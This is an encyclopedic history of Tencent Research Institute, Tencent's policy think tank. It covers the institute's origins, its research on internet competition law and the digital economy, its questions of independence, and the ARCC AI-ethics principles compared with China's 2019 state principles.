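# The history of Tencent Research Institute, 2007 to 2026

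## The 2007 laboratory and the policy institute that took its name

Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院) is the policy and social research unit of Tencent, a Chinese internet company. Its researchers write about internet law, the digital economy and AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, principles and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Accounts usually date the institute from 2007. Tencent opened a Tencent Research Institute around then, but it was an engineering laboratory, and its announced programme included no law, policy or social research. Some years later, a different staff was working under the same name. It is hard to establish when that change happened, and whether the laboratory became the policy institute or only passed on its name.

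Tencent was founded in 1998 and is based in Shenzhen, in southern China. Its best-known products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tencent Holdings*, are the messaging services QQ and WeChat (Weixin in Chinese). In 2007 it was still a mid-sized company, with revenue of 3.82 billion renminbi (RMB) and about 300 million active messaging accounts, according to its *Annual Report 2007*. Ten years later, Fortune (2017) put its market value at nearly $300 billion, the highest in Asia. AI has since become central to its plans. IMD, a Swiss business school, describes a reorganisation in May 2025 that gave Tencent one department for large language models and another for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Tencent, which owns the institute, therefore builds and sells much of the technology whose regulation the institute studies.

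A corporate think tank is a policy research body that a company owns, staffs and funds. It produces reports, indices, books and conferences on public questions, whereas a corporate laboratory produces technology and a government-relations office puts the company's case to officials. Think tank staff may well do some of the lobbying too. Tencent's competitor Alibaba runs the Ali Research Institute, which held a think tank summit in January 2017 where a Tsinghua University team released the *Big Data Report on Chinese Think Tanks* (2017). Researchers at corporate think tanks can draw on product data and working knowledge that outside academics would have to ask for, but the company that pays them has a stake in their conclusions.

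### The engineering laboratory

Tencent (2006) announced its plan for the laboratory on 9 October 2006. It would invest more than RMB 100 million in an institute to develop its core technologies, with branches in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen so that it could work closely with leading universities. The institute would cover six research fields, which were storage, data mining, multimedia, Chinese language processing, distributed networks and information security. Ma Huateng, Tencent's chief executive, summed up the culture he wanted as CPEI, for cooperation, practicality, exploring and innovation. He expected the institute to rank among the world's leading centres of internet technology within a few years.

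When Tencent announced the opening, it said it had spent more than a year preparing and again gave the investment as more than RMB 100 million. It appointed its chief architect, Zheng Quanzhan, as head. The three sites and five of the six laboratories were as planned, though data mining had been renamed data analysis. Wireless technology had replaced information security as the sixth laboratory.

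The institute hoped to have a staff "in the number of tens" by the following year, and each laboratory would pick two to four topics. The data analysis laboratory, for example, would classify Tencent's users into types so that the company could offer them personalised services. The institute also planned to work in joint laboratories with leading research organisations, including Zhejiang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology.

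Zheng described Tencent as a pyramid whose three levels were the research institute, an innovation center and the business units. The institute would lay technical foundations for the next two to five years, and an "express channel" would carry its results into applications. Zheng also wanted Tencent's scattered development teams to exchange information through the institute, and he planned regular sessions with other companies' research institutes.

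Xiong Minghua, Tencent's co-chief technology officer, made the case for the spending. Xiong said Chinese internet companies had concentrated on applications and often lacked a firm grasp of the underlying technology, which left them following foreign competitors. The announcement described two ways a company could become an innovator. It could start with research, which was direct but risky, or start with products and turn to research once it had the earnings and skills. Tencent's path resembles the second. Xiong said eight years in business had given the company the people and resources to invest more. Tencent described the institute as the first research institute funded by a Chinese internet company.

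Tencent did not state what period the RMB 100 million covered, so the size of the commitment is hard to judge. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2007* (2008) reports research and development expenses of RMB 376 million for the year, up from RMB 297 million in 2006. That increase, about RMB 79 million, was smaller than the sum announced for the laboratory, so the money can hardly all have been new research spending in 2007 unless Tencent cut other research. It may have been spread over several years, paid for premises and equipment, or included teams that Tencent already employed.

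Law, policy and social research do not appear in the 2006 plan or in the announcement of the opening. The closest topic is user classification, because sorting people by their online behaviour raises legal questions about privacy, but Tencent presented it only as a way to improve services.

The opening announcement is undated, but 2007 is a fairly safe inference. Xiong referred to the company's "eight-year history", which fits 2006 or 2007 because Tencent was founded in 1998. If the year of preparation began with the plan of October 2006, the laboratory opened in the last months of 2007. The numbering of Tencent's old press pages, which runs in reverse date order, supports this. The announcement falls between a page of 9 August 2007, on which Tencent (2007) reported an innovation award to Ma from the city of Shenzhen, and a page of 22 November, on which Tencent (2007) reported a corporate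 citizenship prize for its founders. No dated news report of the opening has been found. Ma did not name the laboratory in his statement to shareholders for that year, although he covered games, advertising, messaging and account security at some length.

### One institute or two

By 2009 Tencent was also supporting legal research. On 28 August, Tencent and Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, which is known for its work on intellectual property, announced a postdoctoral research base at the company (Tencent, 2009). The university would send researchers each year to study internet law, media law and intellectual property law. Their first topics included the protection of personal information online and copyright licensing in digital media, subjects close to the policy institute's later work. Chen Yidan, a co-founder of Tencent and its chief administration officer, spoke for the company.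 The laboratory had no visible part in the project, and the announcement mentions neither Tencent Research Institute nor Zheng.

The laboratory meanwhile carried on with engineering, and more than four years after it opened, Tencent Research Institute was still a technical body under its original head. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua-Tencent Joint lab held the 2011 Annual Review Meeting in Beijing* (2012) lists Zheng among those present as a vice-president of Tencent and president of Tencent Research Institute. The joint laboratory with Tsinghua dated from 2010. Its projects included part of a state programme on cloud computing, work on search engines and browsers, and a fund for outside research on subjects such as speech retrieval on mobile devices.

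The last known record of the laboratory also dates from January 2012. There is no known notice of a closure, a merger or a change of mission. In April 2016, Tencent set up a technical group for AI research and called it Tencent AI Lab. The choice of name is consistent with the older name having passed to another group by then, but it does not establish how or when that happened.

The policy institute has no known founding notice either. The closest thing to one is a Hong Kong University of Science and Technology biography, *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, which says Guo Kaitian "led the formation" of the institute but does not give the year. Guo, a senior Tencent executive with a law degree from Zhongnan, chairs both Tencent Research Institute and Tencent's charitable foundation. Since September 2007 he has overseen public policy and legal affairs at Tencent, along with information security,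 public relations, administration, infrastructure projects and procurement.

Tencent Research Institute's web domain, tisi.org, may reflect an earlier name. The letters do not abbreviate the present English name, and the site tags its own English articles "TRI-EN". They could stand for a title such as "Tencent Internet and Society Institute", but no page that spells them out has been found, so this is a guess. The policy institute was using its present name by 2017, when it published a book on artificial intelligence.

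The record allows two readings. Tencent may have had a single institute from 2007 and changed its mission from storage and networks to law and economics. The shared name and owner support this reading, as does the habit of dating the policy institute from 2007. Guo's biography supports it only weakly. He took charge of a wide portfolio, including infrastructure and procurement, in September 2007, in the weeks when the laboratory must have been opening, so he might have helped set up three research sites. Alternatively, Tencent may have had two bodies, one after the other or for a time side by side, and the second took the name of the first.

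The evidence suggests that the laboratory and the policy institute were separate bodies. An architect of software systems led the laboratory, while lawyers have led the policy institute. Their lines of command also differed. Xiong, a chief technology officer, spoke for the laboratory, whereas Guo, the policy institute's chairman, is the executive responsible for legal affairs and public policy. None of the laboratory's six fields is among the policy institute's research areas. If the two were one body and Guo led its formation, it is odd that the 2007 announcement quotes Ma, Xiong and Zheng but leaves him out. The legal research that Tencent sponsored in 2009 also developed separately from the laboratory, which was fully active at the time.

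None of this is proof. A one-line credit in a company executive's biography is weak evidence of who founded what, and an institute can change its head, staff and subject within a few years and still be the same unit on an organisation chart. A record of staff or budget moving from the laboratory to the policy institute would settle the question, but no such record is known. The evidence therefore supports 2007 as the year the name was first used, but not as the start of the policy work. Unless two bodies used the name at once, the policy institute took it over sometime between early 2012 and 2017.

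### The institute's place in Tencent

The policy institute describes itself as "a public strategy research unit of Tencent" in an author's note reproduced on *Caict*, a page from the bookseller Porchlight Books. The institute names Tencent's range of products, practical experience and "huge data asset" as its advantage, and the "healthy, orderly development" of the digital economy and society as its aim.

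The institute's website groups its research under law and policy, digital society, and industrial economy. Separate projects cover AI and society, future cities, and Tech for Good (科技向善), a programme on the social uses of technology whose name later became part of Tencent's corporate mission. Two of the English articles that the institute posted in April 2020 were about competition rules for data and for internet companies. Others covered remote working, the effect of the coronavirus on Chinese growth, fairness in automated hiring, rules against "rogue AI", and whether a new era of quantum computing was approaching.

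The institute also works on foreign policy. *Xiaogang Zha (Dr)*, a biography from the International Institute of Communications, a communications policy forum, names Zha as director of Tencent Research Institute's Center for International Policy Research. Zha came to Tencent from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, where he was deputy director of the research department, and had earlier been a diplomat in China's foreign ministry.

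The dean of the institute is Jason Si (司晓, Si Xiao), who took his doctorate in law at Zhongnan, the university where Guo studied and with which Tencent set up its research base in 2009. Before joining Tencent, he held senior positions at the internet companies Netease and Xunlei. Stanford Law School's *Jason Si* (2019), a conference biography, lists him as dean of the institute, general manager of Public Strategy Research, and director of public policy. FOSI's *Jason Si*, an undated biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, lists him as dean, director of the Public Strategy Research Department, and vice general legal counsel of the Tencent group. The two texts are almost identical apart from the job titles, so they probably date from around the same time, though it is not clear which came first.

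Si has since risen to vice president of Tencent while remaining dean. The biography *Jason Si*, from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes him as responsible for Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. It also credits him with starting the Tech for Good project and organising the Digital China Index, and names him as editor-in-chief of the journal *Internet Frontiers*.

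Si is also an industry professor at Zhongnan and a distinguished senior research fellow at two Hong Kong universities. He supervises doctoral students at Tsinghua and master's students at Tsinghua and Peking University, and he sits on the council of the China Law Society. The company and the institute can be hard to tell apart in their dealings with universities. CUHK LAW (2025) reported that Si signed a framework agreement on AI legal research with the Hong Kong faculty on Tencent's behalf in August 2025, and that the partnership included plans for a "CUHK LAW – Tencent Research Institute Cyberlaw Forum".

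This combination of posts matters more for judging the institute's work than anything in its description of itself. A director of public policy manages a company's relations with government, and a deputy general counsel handles its legal affairs. Si has held both jobs while running the institute, which publishes research on the rules his employer must follow. The institute therefore lacks the separation between research and advocacy that a reader would expect of a university department. Its research may still be sound, and a lawyer who has handled such cases from inside may understand them better than a professor who has not. The overlap extends to Tencent's products. In *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice* (2024), an article for the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Si gave the institute's Shenzhen address as his affiliation, used Tencent's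 own Hunyuan model as his main example and credited the company with a technical breakthrough.

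## Internet law and the digital economy: research on rules that bind its owner

The institute's work on internet law and on measuring China's digital economy overlapped with Tencent's business long before the institute wrote about large models. The legal research dealt with how internet companies may treat each other's products and data, a question Tencent had already gone to court over. The measurements used data from Tencent and other platforms, and Tencent publicised the results alongside its own products.

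### The internet clause

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law dates from 1993, five years before Tencent was founded. It prohibits conduct such as passing off, commercial bribery, false advertising and the theft of trade secrets. Article 2, a general clause, requires businesses to act fairly and honestly. The government's official explanation of the first revision, reproduced in JETRO's *关于《中华人民共和国反不正当竞争法（修订草案）》的说明* (2017), acknowledged that the 1993 law's list of prohibited acts did not cover newer kinds of unfair conduct. The legislature passed the revision in 2017, adding Article 12, usually called the internet clause.

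Article 12 prohibited companies from using technical means to disrupt products or services that another company lawfully provided online. The text, set out in Changhao Wei's *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (2025), named three such acts: inserting links into another company's product, or redirecting its users, without that company's consent; misleading, deceiving or forcing users into altering, closing or uninstalling the product; and "maliciously" making one's own product incompatible with the other company's. A final item covered any other act that disrupted the product. Regulators could fine offenders RMB 100,000 to 500,000, or up to RMB 3 million in serious cases.

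The ban on misleading users closely fits a case Tencent had already won against Qihoo 360, a Beijing security-software company. Qihoo had released a program called KouKou Bodyguard and advertised it as protection for QQ users. Once installed, the program inspected QQ and warned users, in messages quoted by the United Nations intellectual property agency WIPO, that QQ had "a serious health problem" and that 31 of 40 tested items were faulty. It also listed the absence of Qihoo's main product, 360 Safeguard, as a danger. If users accepted the one-click repair, the program replaced QQ's security screen with its own, according to the case summary in JETRO's *2014年中国法院10大知识产权案件简介*.

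Tencent sued Qihoo 360 for unfair competition and sought RMB 125 million. In April 2013 the Guangdong High Court awarded it RMB 5 million. Marbridge Daily's *Tencent Wins Unfair Competition Suit Against Qihoo 360* (2013) attributes the gap to a lack of evidence for the larger sum. The Supreme People's Court upheld the ruling in February 2014. According to Gao's *3Q大战”持续3年终落幕 360终审败诉* (2014), the court held that Qihoo had attached itself to QQ's user base and disparaged QQ to promote its own security software.

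In November 2010, during its dispute with Qihoo, Tencent announced that QQ would no longer run on computers with Qihoo's software installed, so users had to choose between the two. Qihoo sued separately for abuse of a dominant position, arguing that Tencent had more than half of the market for instant messaging on personal computers in mainland China. The Supreme People's Court rejected the claim in October 2014. *Qihoo 360 v Tencent* (Evans and Zhang, 2014) describes the ruling as the court's first antitrust decision. The industry ministry had already published draft rules on competition between internet services in January 2011. *China Drafts Measures for Fair Competition and Consumer Protection on the Internet* (Liu and Page, 2011) traces those rules to the fight between the two companies.

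Article 12 could therefore help or hurt Tencent. If another company released software like KouKou Bodyguard, Tencent could cite a specific prohibition and complain to a regulator as well as sue. But the incompatibility rule describes conduct close to what Tencent had done to users of Qihoo's software. Much depends on the meaning of "maliciously", which the law does not define.

Tian and Zhu discussed this point, among others, in the institute's comments on the clause. They approved of the new provision and said it had absorbed useful experience from court decisions and industry practice. They also discussed how it should fit with related laws, and offered a more detailed reading of malicious incompatibility and data competition. The American Chamber of Commerce in China likewise treats Article 12 as codifying existing case law, though it calls the article one of the most debated parts of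 the revision. Some of the best-known case law came from Tencent's own victory over Qihoo, so the institute was partly praising a rule that its owner had helped establish through litigation.

The comments cannot have shaped the clause, because they discuss the law after its revision. They date from late 2017 at the earliest, so the legal work overlapped with the institute's turn to AI, the subject of a book it published that year. Officials met with companies while drafting, and Tencent may have had a say in those meetings, but no known record lists the institute as a participant.

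### Who may take whose data

The institute's study of data competition, by Tian, Cao and Zhu, examined a problem that the 2017 revision had not addressed directly. Companies often want data that another company has collected, and they may scrape it, or copy it automatically, from a website or app. Tian, Cao and Zhu argued that unfair competition for data was increasing and held back the industry's long-term development. They identified disputes over how companies acquire data and how they use it, and proposed developing rules from the existing Anti-Unfair Competition Law to serve the public interest, industrial development and users' rights.

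In a data dispute, a court that applies unfair competition law will mostly ask whether the company that took the data behaved badly. Under anti-monopoly law, it would ask whether the company that holds the data has too much power and has abused it. CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2018) reported that Chinese academics and practitioners were beginning to take the idea of "data monopoly" seriously, although nobody had yet applied the Anti-Monopoly Law directly to a data conflict. Tencent holds an enormous amount of data, so it had more to fear from anti-monopoly law than from unfair competition law.

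In 2021, ByteDance, the owner of the video app Douyin, accused Tencent of blocking links to Douyin on WeChat and QQ. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance argued that users have "the absolute right to control their own data" and that this right should override the platform's. Experts were divided. Yang Dong, who directs a research centre on financial technology, told the newspaper that data belongs to both users and platforms, because users supply the raw material and platforms process it.

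Still, the institute's starting point was conventional, and a lawyer with no connection to Tencent could easily have made its proposal. Chinese courts were already settling most data disputes under Article 2 of the same law. The legal scholar Wei Yuanshan (2023), in *我国反不正当竞争法商业数据专条的制度构建*, found 32 such cases, and the courts accepted the scraping as legitimate in four of them. Wei complained that such a general clause led to inconsistent rulings and gave companies little idea of what they were allowed to do.

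In November 2022 the government published a draft revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law that would have expanded it from 33 articles to 48. In *《反不正当竞争法（修订草案征求意见稿）》要点解读*, Gong, Shi and colleagues (2022) counted about ten new or amended provisions on the digital economy, including a separate article on commercial data. Wei Yuanshan thought this article defined the data poorly, did not classify the prohibited acts well and needed better exceptions.

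The legislature passed a shorter law, with 41 articles, in June 2025, and it took effect on 15 October. In *关于《中华人民共和国反不正当竞争法（修订草案）》的说明*, Luo (2025), the head of the market regulator, gave the government's reasons for the revision, including that some platforms were using data, algorithms and platform rules to compete unfairly. The internet clause is now Article 13 and covers those methods as well as technical ones. A new paragraph prohibits companies from using improper means, such as fraud, coercion or breaking technical protections, to obtain or use data that another company lawfully holds, if this harms that company and disrupts competition.

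The data paragraph is close to what the institute had proposed, since it covers both acquisition and use and sits in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The similarity is not evidence of influence, because courts and academics had been working along the same lines. The paragraph does not define data, list exceptions, or settle whether users or platforms have the stronger claim, which was the central issue in ByteDance's argument. The wording of the ban on malicious incompatibility is unchanged, and the term is still undefined.

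The result is mixed for Tencent. Holders of large amounts of data now have a specific rule against scrapers, and courts have begun to use the new provisions. In June 2026, MLex's *China court applies new competition rules in platform scraping case* (2026) reported a ruling against an individual who had unlawfully obtained and used user data from a professional networking platform. But the revision also bars platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, and requires them to set fair competition rules, handle complaints and report violations by merchants to the regulator. The maximum fine under Article 13 rose to RMB 5 million, the same amount Qihoo had to pay Tencent in 2014, but a fine of that size is not much of a deterrent for a company as large as Tencent.

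### The Digital China Index

The institute's best-known work on the economy is an index of how far Chinese provinces and cities have gone digital. It began in 2014 as the "Internet Plus" index and later became the Digital China Index. The edition covering 2018 combined scores for digital industry, government, life and culture, and ranked 31 provincial-level regions and 351 cities. Guangdong came first among the provinces, followed by Jiangsu, Beijing, Zhejiang and Shandong. The leading cities were Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu. The institute found that growth was faster in the east than in the west and that the gap between regions had widened somewhat.

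Tencent Research Institute names ten companies as data sources for that edition: Tencent, JD.com, Didi, Meituan Dianping, Ctrip, Pinduoduo, Kuaishou, Maoyan, Yuewen and Tencent Music. Tencent controls the last two and at the time held shares in several of the others, including JD.com, Meituan and Pinduoduo. Alibaba, Tencent's main rival in payments and cloud computing, is not on the list.

The omission of Alibaba's data could affect the rankings. Alibaba's home city, Hangzhou, is missing from the top five even though it is one of China's main internet centres, while Tencent's home city, Shenzhen, is second. The order may be correct, but the index could understate digital activity in cities where people shop and pay mainly through Alibaba, and readers cannot estimate the error.

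The growth figures also need careful reading, because an index built on platform data can climb quickly when more people and firms start to use the platforms, even if they produce little more than before. According to the 2020 edition (Tencent, 2020), the total index rose 73.2% during 2019. The digital industry component grew fastest, by 91.3%, and accounted for more than 40% of the overall rise. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the industry ministry, instead estimates the size of the digital economy in money. CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) put it at 59.2 trillion yuan in 2024, or 43.8% of GDP, after nominal growth of 9.69%. The two growth rates cover different years and are not directly comparable, but no plausible change in economic output would explain a rise of 73% in a year.

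Tencent itself is the clearest example of a user of the index. The institute released the 2020 edition at Tencent's Global Digital Ecosystem Summit, where the head of the company's cloud business announced RMB 10 billion in support for small and medium-sized companies and promised them 100 online software products. The finding that industry was the fastest-growing part of the digital economy suited Tencent, which was selling digital services to industry. No government decision is known to have relied on the index.

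### How independent the research is

Critics can object that the institute is not independent enough for its findings to be accepted without question. Its dean, Jason Si, has also directed Tencent's public policy work, and outsiders cannot check the company data behind some of its results. Publication in the journal *Internet Frontiers* (互联网前沿) would not count as outside review, because Si edits it.

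Si's own writing shows how the two roles mix. Si (2021) published an article on using digital technology for social problems in a policy journal overseen by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet. Si argued that large companies were moving beyond traditional corporate responsibility and, after mentioning Danone and BASF, gave Tencent's new "sustainable social value" strategy as an example. The byline gave both of Si's titles, so readers could see Si's interest in the company, but the article was still a Tencent vice-president's favourable account of Tencent.

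The reply to this objection is that platform data and first-hand knowledge of such disputes are hard to find elsewhere, and that the institute does much of its work with universities and state bodies. In 2021, for example, it studied the digital economy in China, the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea with the Institute of Industrial Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to Tencent Research Institute, the team used OECD input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, and trade data from a Beijing university. The team found that manufacturing made up a relatively large share of the digital economy in China and South Korea, while services made up a large share in the United States. Other economists could use the same tables to test this result.

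Secret data is hardly a concern with the legal papers, because statutes and judgments are public and anyone can compare the institute's reading of Article 12 with the text. The conflict of interest matters more, because it can influence which questions the researchers ask. A study of how companies wrongly take data can be accurate and still draw attention away from companies that hold too much of it. Tencent's experience in court may well have improved the analysis, but it was limited to one side of each case.

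The argument from unique data is strongest for the index, because ordinary statistics would struggle to capture monthly or yearly activity on ten platforms across 351 cities. But the index is also the work that outsiders are least able to verify, and bringing in a university would only partly help. Peking University hosts a comparable project, led by the mathematician Zhang Pingwen, that assembles separate indices from many organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Qihoo 360. The project has a wider base than Tencent's circle of companies and an academic in charge, but Alibaba Cloud's head of marketing is responsible for that company's contribution.

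## The turn to AI: a 2017 book and the four principles of 2018

The institute had been measuring the digital economy for about three years when it began to publish on artificial intelligence. It soon moved from describing the technology to proposing how to govern it. In 2018 Ma Huateng, known in English as Pony Ma, named four qualities that AI should have, and the institute expanded them into a set of principles. A state committee issued its own principles in June 2019, and some of the wording is close enough to Tencent's to suggest that Tencent influenced it.

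### Dating the turn

Chinese officials rethought their AI strategy after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ding reported in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), an Oxford University study, that two professors who consulted on the national AI plan called the match a "Sputnik moment". In April 2016, Tencent founded Tencent AI Lab to do basic research in machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and language processing. The lab grew to more than 70 researchers with doctorates and 300 engineers. It was separate from the policy institute, so its founding doesn't show when the institute became interested in AI.

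No AI publication by the institute from 2016 is known. Its earliest dated AI work is an online survey of attitudes, held in May and June 2017. The State Council released China's national AI plan the following month, on 20 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The institute also worked with the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin on a white paper about AI talent, *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017). The paper compares the AI strategies of the United States, China, Britain and Japan, and finds that the United States had more than seven times as many universities working on AI as China. It covers China's new plan, so the institute probably finished it after July.

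The institute and the data company IT Juzi also estimated investment in AI. Ding cites their figure of $9.6 billion for Chinese AI companies, about a third of the world total. The Wuzhen Institute, another Chinese research group, estimated $2.6 billion for 2012 to 2016. The period the higher figure covers is unclear, and the two groups may have counted different companies as AI firms.

The turn is therefore better dated to 2017, although the institute may have started preparing the survey earlier. The survey ended before the national plan was released, so the plan cannot have prompted it. But the government had already signalled its interest in February 2017, when it added AI to its list of science megaprojects, and the institute would have known this.

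### The 2017 book

In November 2017 the institute released a Chinese book whose title translates as *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative*. It wrote the book with CAICT's Internet Law Research Center, Tencent AI Lab and Tencent's open platform, which serves outside software developers. The publisher was Renmin University Press, according to *Syllabus*, a reading list by Ding, Fischer and colleagues (2020). CAICT's center advises government departments on legislation and policy, so company researchers wrote the book with people who worked directly for the state.

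The book has seven parts. It starts with the history of AI and the gap between what experts and the public understand by the term, then covers the industry, the competition between countries, and the effects on individuals, businesses and society. The opening chapter reports the survey from May and June, which drew 2,968 responses through Tencent's questionnaire service. Respondents said how much of nine kinds of work they would hand over to AI. In services and industry, 42% wanted AI to do most of the work under human supervision, and another 40% thought it could replace people. In medicine and diagnostics, 49% wanted people to do most of the work with support from AI. Respondents were most reluctant to hand over design and art, where 47% thought people should do the work themselves and only 4% thought AI could replace them.

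About 83% of respondents who considered themselves very knowledgeable about AI expected it to benefit society, against 59% of those who knew little about it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute suggested that a lack of understanding may lead to "ignorant fear". The survey cannot establish this, because more than half the respondents had jobs connected with AI, directly or indirectly, and people who build or profit from a technology have other reasons to think well of it. The institute acknowledged that the sample, two-thirds male and highly educated, could not represent China as a whole.

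On ethics, the book discussed the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up at a conference in California in January 2017. Only one of the more than 150 people there worked for a Chinese institution, so a detailed Chinese discussion of the principles within the year was unusual. According to Ding, who translated parts of the book, it called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The second phrase probably refers to the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves.

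The book also urged China to write guidelines for AI ethics and to go "from being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation, education and training, and in responding to the problems AI causes. Ding reads this as a proposal to gain a strategic advantage by leading on ethics and safety. Calling for strong regulation in general terms carried little risk for Tencent, because the cost to the company would depend on which products the rules covered and what they required.

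CAICT launched the book at a seminar on AI and law in November 2017. Jason Si and representatives of the Supreme People's Court attended. The speakers disagreed about how much to worry. Shen Weixing, dean of law at Tsinghua University, said AI was an unalterable social trend that people should embrace without worrying too much. Li Guobin, president of the Beijing Research Institute for Communication Law, wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems before they became pressing.

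Palgrave Macmillan published the English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in October 2020, despite its copyright date. It has 32 chapters and was advertised as a guide to the links between private enterprise and government in China. By then the survey was more than three years old, and the Chinese government had issued the kind of ethical guidelines recommended in the book.

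### Tech for Good

The institute also dates its Tech for Good project to 2017. *Tech for Good* described two aims: using new technology to benefit as many people as possible, and taking responsibility for preventing misuse of products and services. The institute held talks with influential people, ran surveys and organised an annual forum. It also studied how products affected users and society, collected case studies, gave out the WeInnovate Award and sent out a weekly newsletter. The project covered far more than AI. Tony Zhang, a co-founder of Tencent, described Tech for Good as a "product ability", which made it a matter for product designers as well as for the company's charity work.

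In Tencent's social responsibility report for 2018, Ma wrote that he hoped Tech for Good would become part of the company's vision and mission. Tencent adopted it in November 2019, with the wording "Value for users, tech for good". This is the clearest case of the institute changing something outside its own publications, although the change was only to how Tencent described itself.

Ma's examples included accessible design for disabled users and a system that lets parents and schools limit children's gaming. He also wrote that Tencent's facial recognition had helped police reunite more than 1,000 families with missing relatives in two years. Police can use the same system to track people who do not want to be found, a risk that Ma did not discuss. The report also presented Tech for Good alongside a new business strategy. In September 2018 Tencent had reorganised to sell cloud computing and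 other digital services to industries and governments, customers who would value a reputation for responsibility.

### ARCC

Ma proposed in late 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The four Chinese terms all begin with the same character, 可, which works like the English ending "-able". Si put them in an order whose English initials, ARCC, sound like "ark". According to Tencent Research Institute, he said they should be an "ethical ark" that protects the healthy development of AI, as Noah's Ark had preserved human civilisation. The institute then listed commitments under each word.

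"Available" means that AI should benefit as many people as possible and respect human dignity, rights and cultural diversity. The institute also included fairness under this principle. It said developers should use accurate, representative data and look for bias while designing a system, an approach it called "ethics by design". It suggested audits, impact assessments and ethics boards as checks.

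In May 2019, the World Economic Forum published *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, an article on the principles that used Tencent's medical imaging system Miying as an example. According to the article, Miying had studied "billions of medical images" and detected hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases. Tencent's own report gives much lower figures for October 2018, with more than 100 million images and 150,000 high-risk findings. Miying could have grown in the meantime, or the larger number could include images used for training, but the article gives neither explanation.

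Under "reliable", the institute asked for thorough testing, resistance to cyberattacks, protection of privacy, and "digital security, physical security, and political security". In official Chinese usage, "political security" mainly means the security of Communist Party rule, so a foreign reader might take this as a promise that AI will not threaten the party. The term could instead have come from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a well-known February 2018 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, which used the same three headings and included propaganda and state surveillance among threats to political security. The institute did not define the term, and the two meanings can conflict, since a government may use surveillance to protect its hold on power. By April 2020, in slides titled *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), the institute had replaced "political" with "social" without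 giving a reason.

The commitments under "comprehensible" are more carefully limited. Users should know what an AI system is for, what it cannot do and how it may affect them. They should be able to challenge decisions made with AI and get help if it harms them. But the institute asked for "explanation rather than technological transparency", and said that different people need different amounts of information. A regulator may need to examine the technical details, while a loan applicant mainly needs to know why the bank refused. This is sensible, but it also suits Tencent, because the institute gave intellectual property as one reason to disclose less, and the 2020 slides added data privacy and the safety of AI applications.

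The "controllable" principle covers present and future systems. Under it, people should keep effective control of AI, limit where it is used, and ensure that its benefits "substantially outweigh the controllable risks". The institute also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof it will happen. It applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities across most tasks, and to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would exceed them. Both should serve "the interests of humanity" if they ever appear.

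It was unusual for a company to mention superintelligence in its principles in 2018, but the clause states a goal and not how to reach it. For example, it does not require a developer to test for dangerous abilities or to stop training under any conditions. It also fits badly with the rule that weighs benefits against risks people can control, because the main worry about superintelligence is that people could not control it. The World Economic Forum article gave the concern little weight, arguing that fear of extinction should not keep people from pursuing a better future with new technology.

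### From social convention to international law

Si's institute proposed a range of rules for AI, with ethics as "just the beginning". The lightest are social conventions, moral rules and self-regulation by companies, and ARCC belongs in this group. Binding standards and regulations come next, such as the laws that many countries were writing for self-driving cars. Criminal law would punish people who use AI maliciously, and international law would deal with problems such as lethal autonomous weapons, on which some scholars wanted a United Nations convention.

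The scheme addresses a common complaint about corporate ethics, that companies offer principles in order to avoid laws. But it has no test for deciding when self-regulation is no longer enough, so a company could accept the whole range and still argue that each of its own products belongs at the light end. The range is also not strictly ordered by force, because a treaty may be harder to enforce than a national regulation.

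The institute had listed ethics boards as one possible safeguard, and China has since moved toward requiring ethics review. A draft regulation, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies and universities that develop AI to set up review committees or hire outside ones. The committees must confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026.

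### Did ARCC influence the state?

In March 2019, before the state committee published its principles, the chief executives of Tencent and Baidu submitted proposals for AI ethics rules during the annual meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body. Tencent's dealt with the uses of AI in society and their consequences, according to Danit Gal, an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation.

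Two sets of principles followed within months. On 31 May the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a draft self-discipline pledge and invited comments until the end of June. CAICT had led the founding of the alliance in October 2017, and Tencent was one of its 29 council vice-chairs, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). On 17 June a national committee of experts on AI governance issued eight principles, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). Both texts share many principles with ARCC, including fairness, privacy and human well-being, but differ on several points.

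| Subject | ARCC, 2018 | Draft industry pledge, May 2019 | State committee, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People keep effective control and set limits on use | People can supervise a system and take over promptly | AI becomes more controllable and easier to supervise |
| Explanation | Explanations vary with the audience; intellectual property counts | Decisions are open to accurate description, monitoring and reproduction | AI becomes more transparent and, in time, auditable |
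| Responsibility | Victims of harm get relief | Each stage has clear duties; insurance spreads the risk | Developers, users and beneficiaries all have responsibilities |
| Platform monopolies | No mention | Members try to break them | Developers and others avoid them |
| Future AI | AGI and ASI serve humanity | Research on potential risks continues | Research covers risks from more advanced AI |

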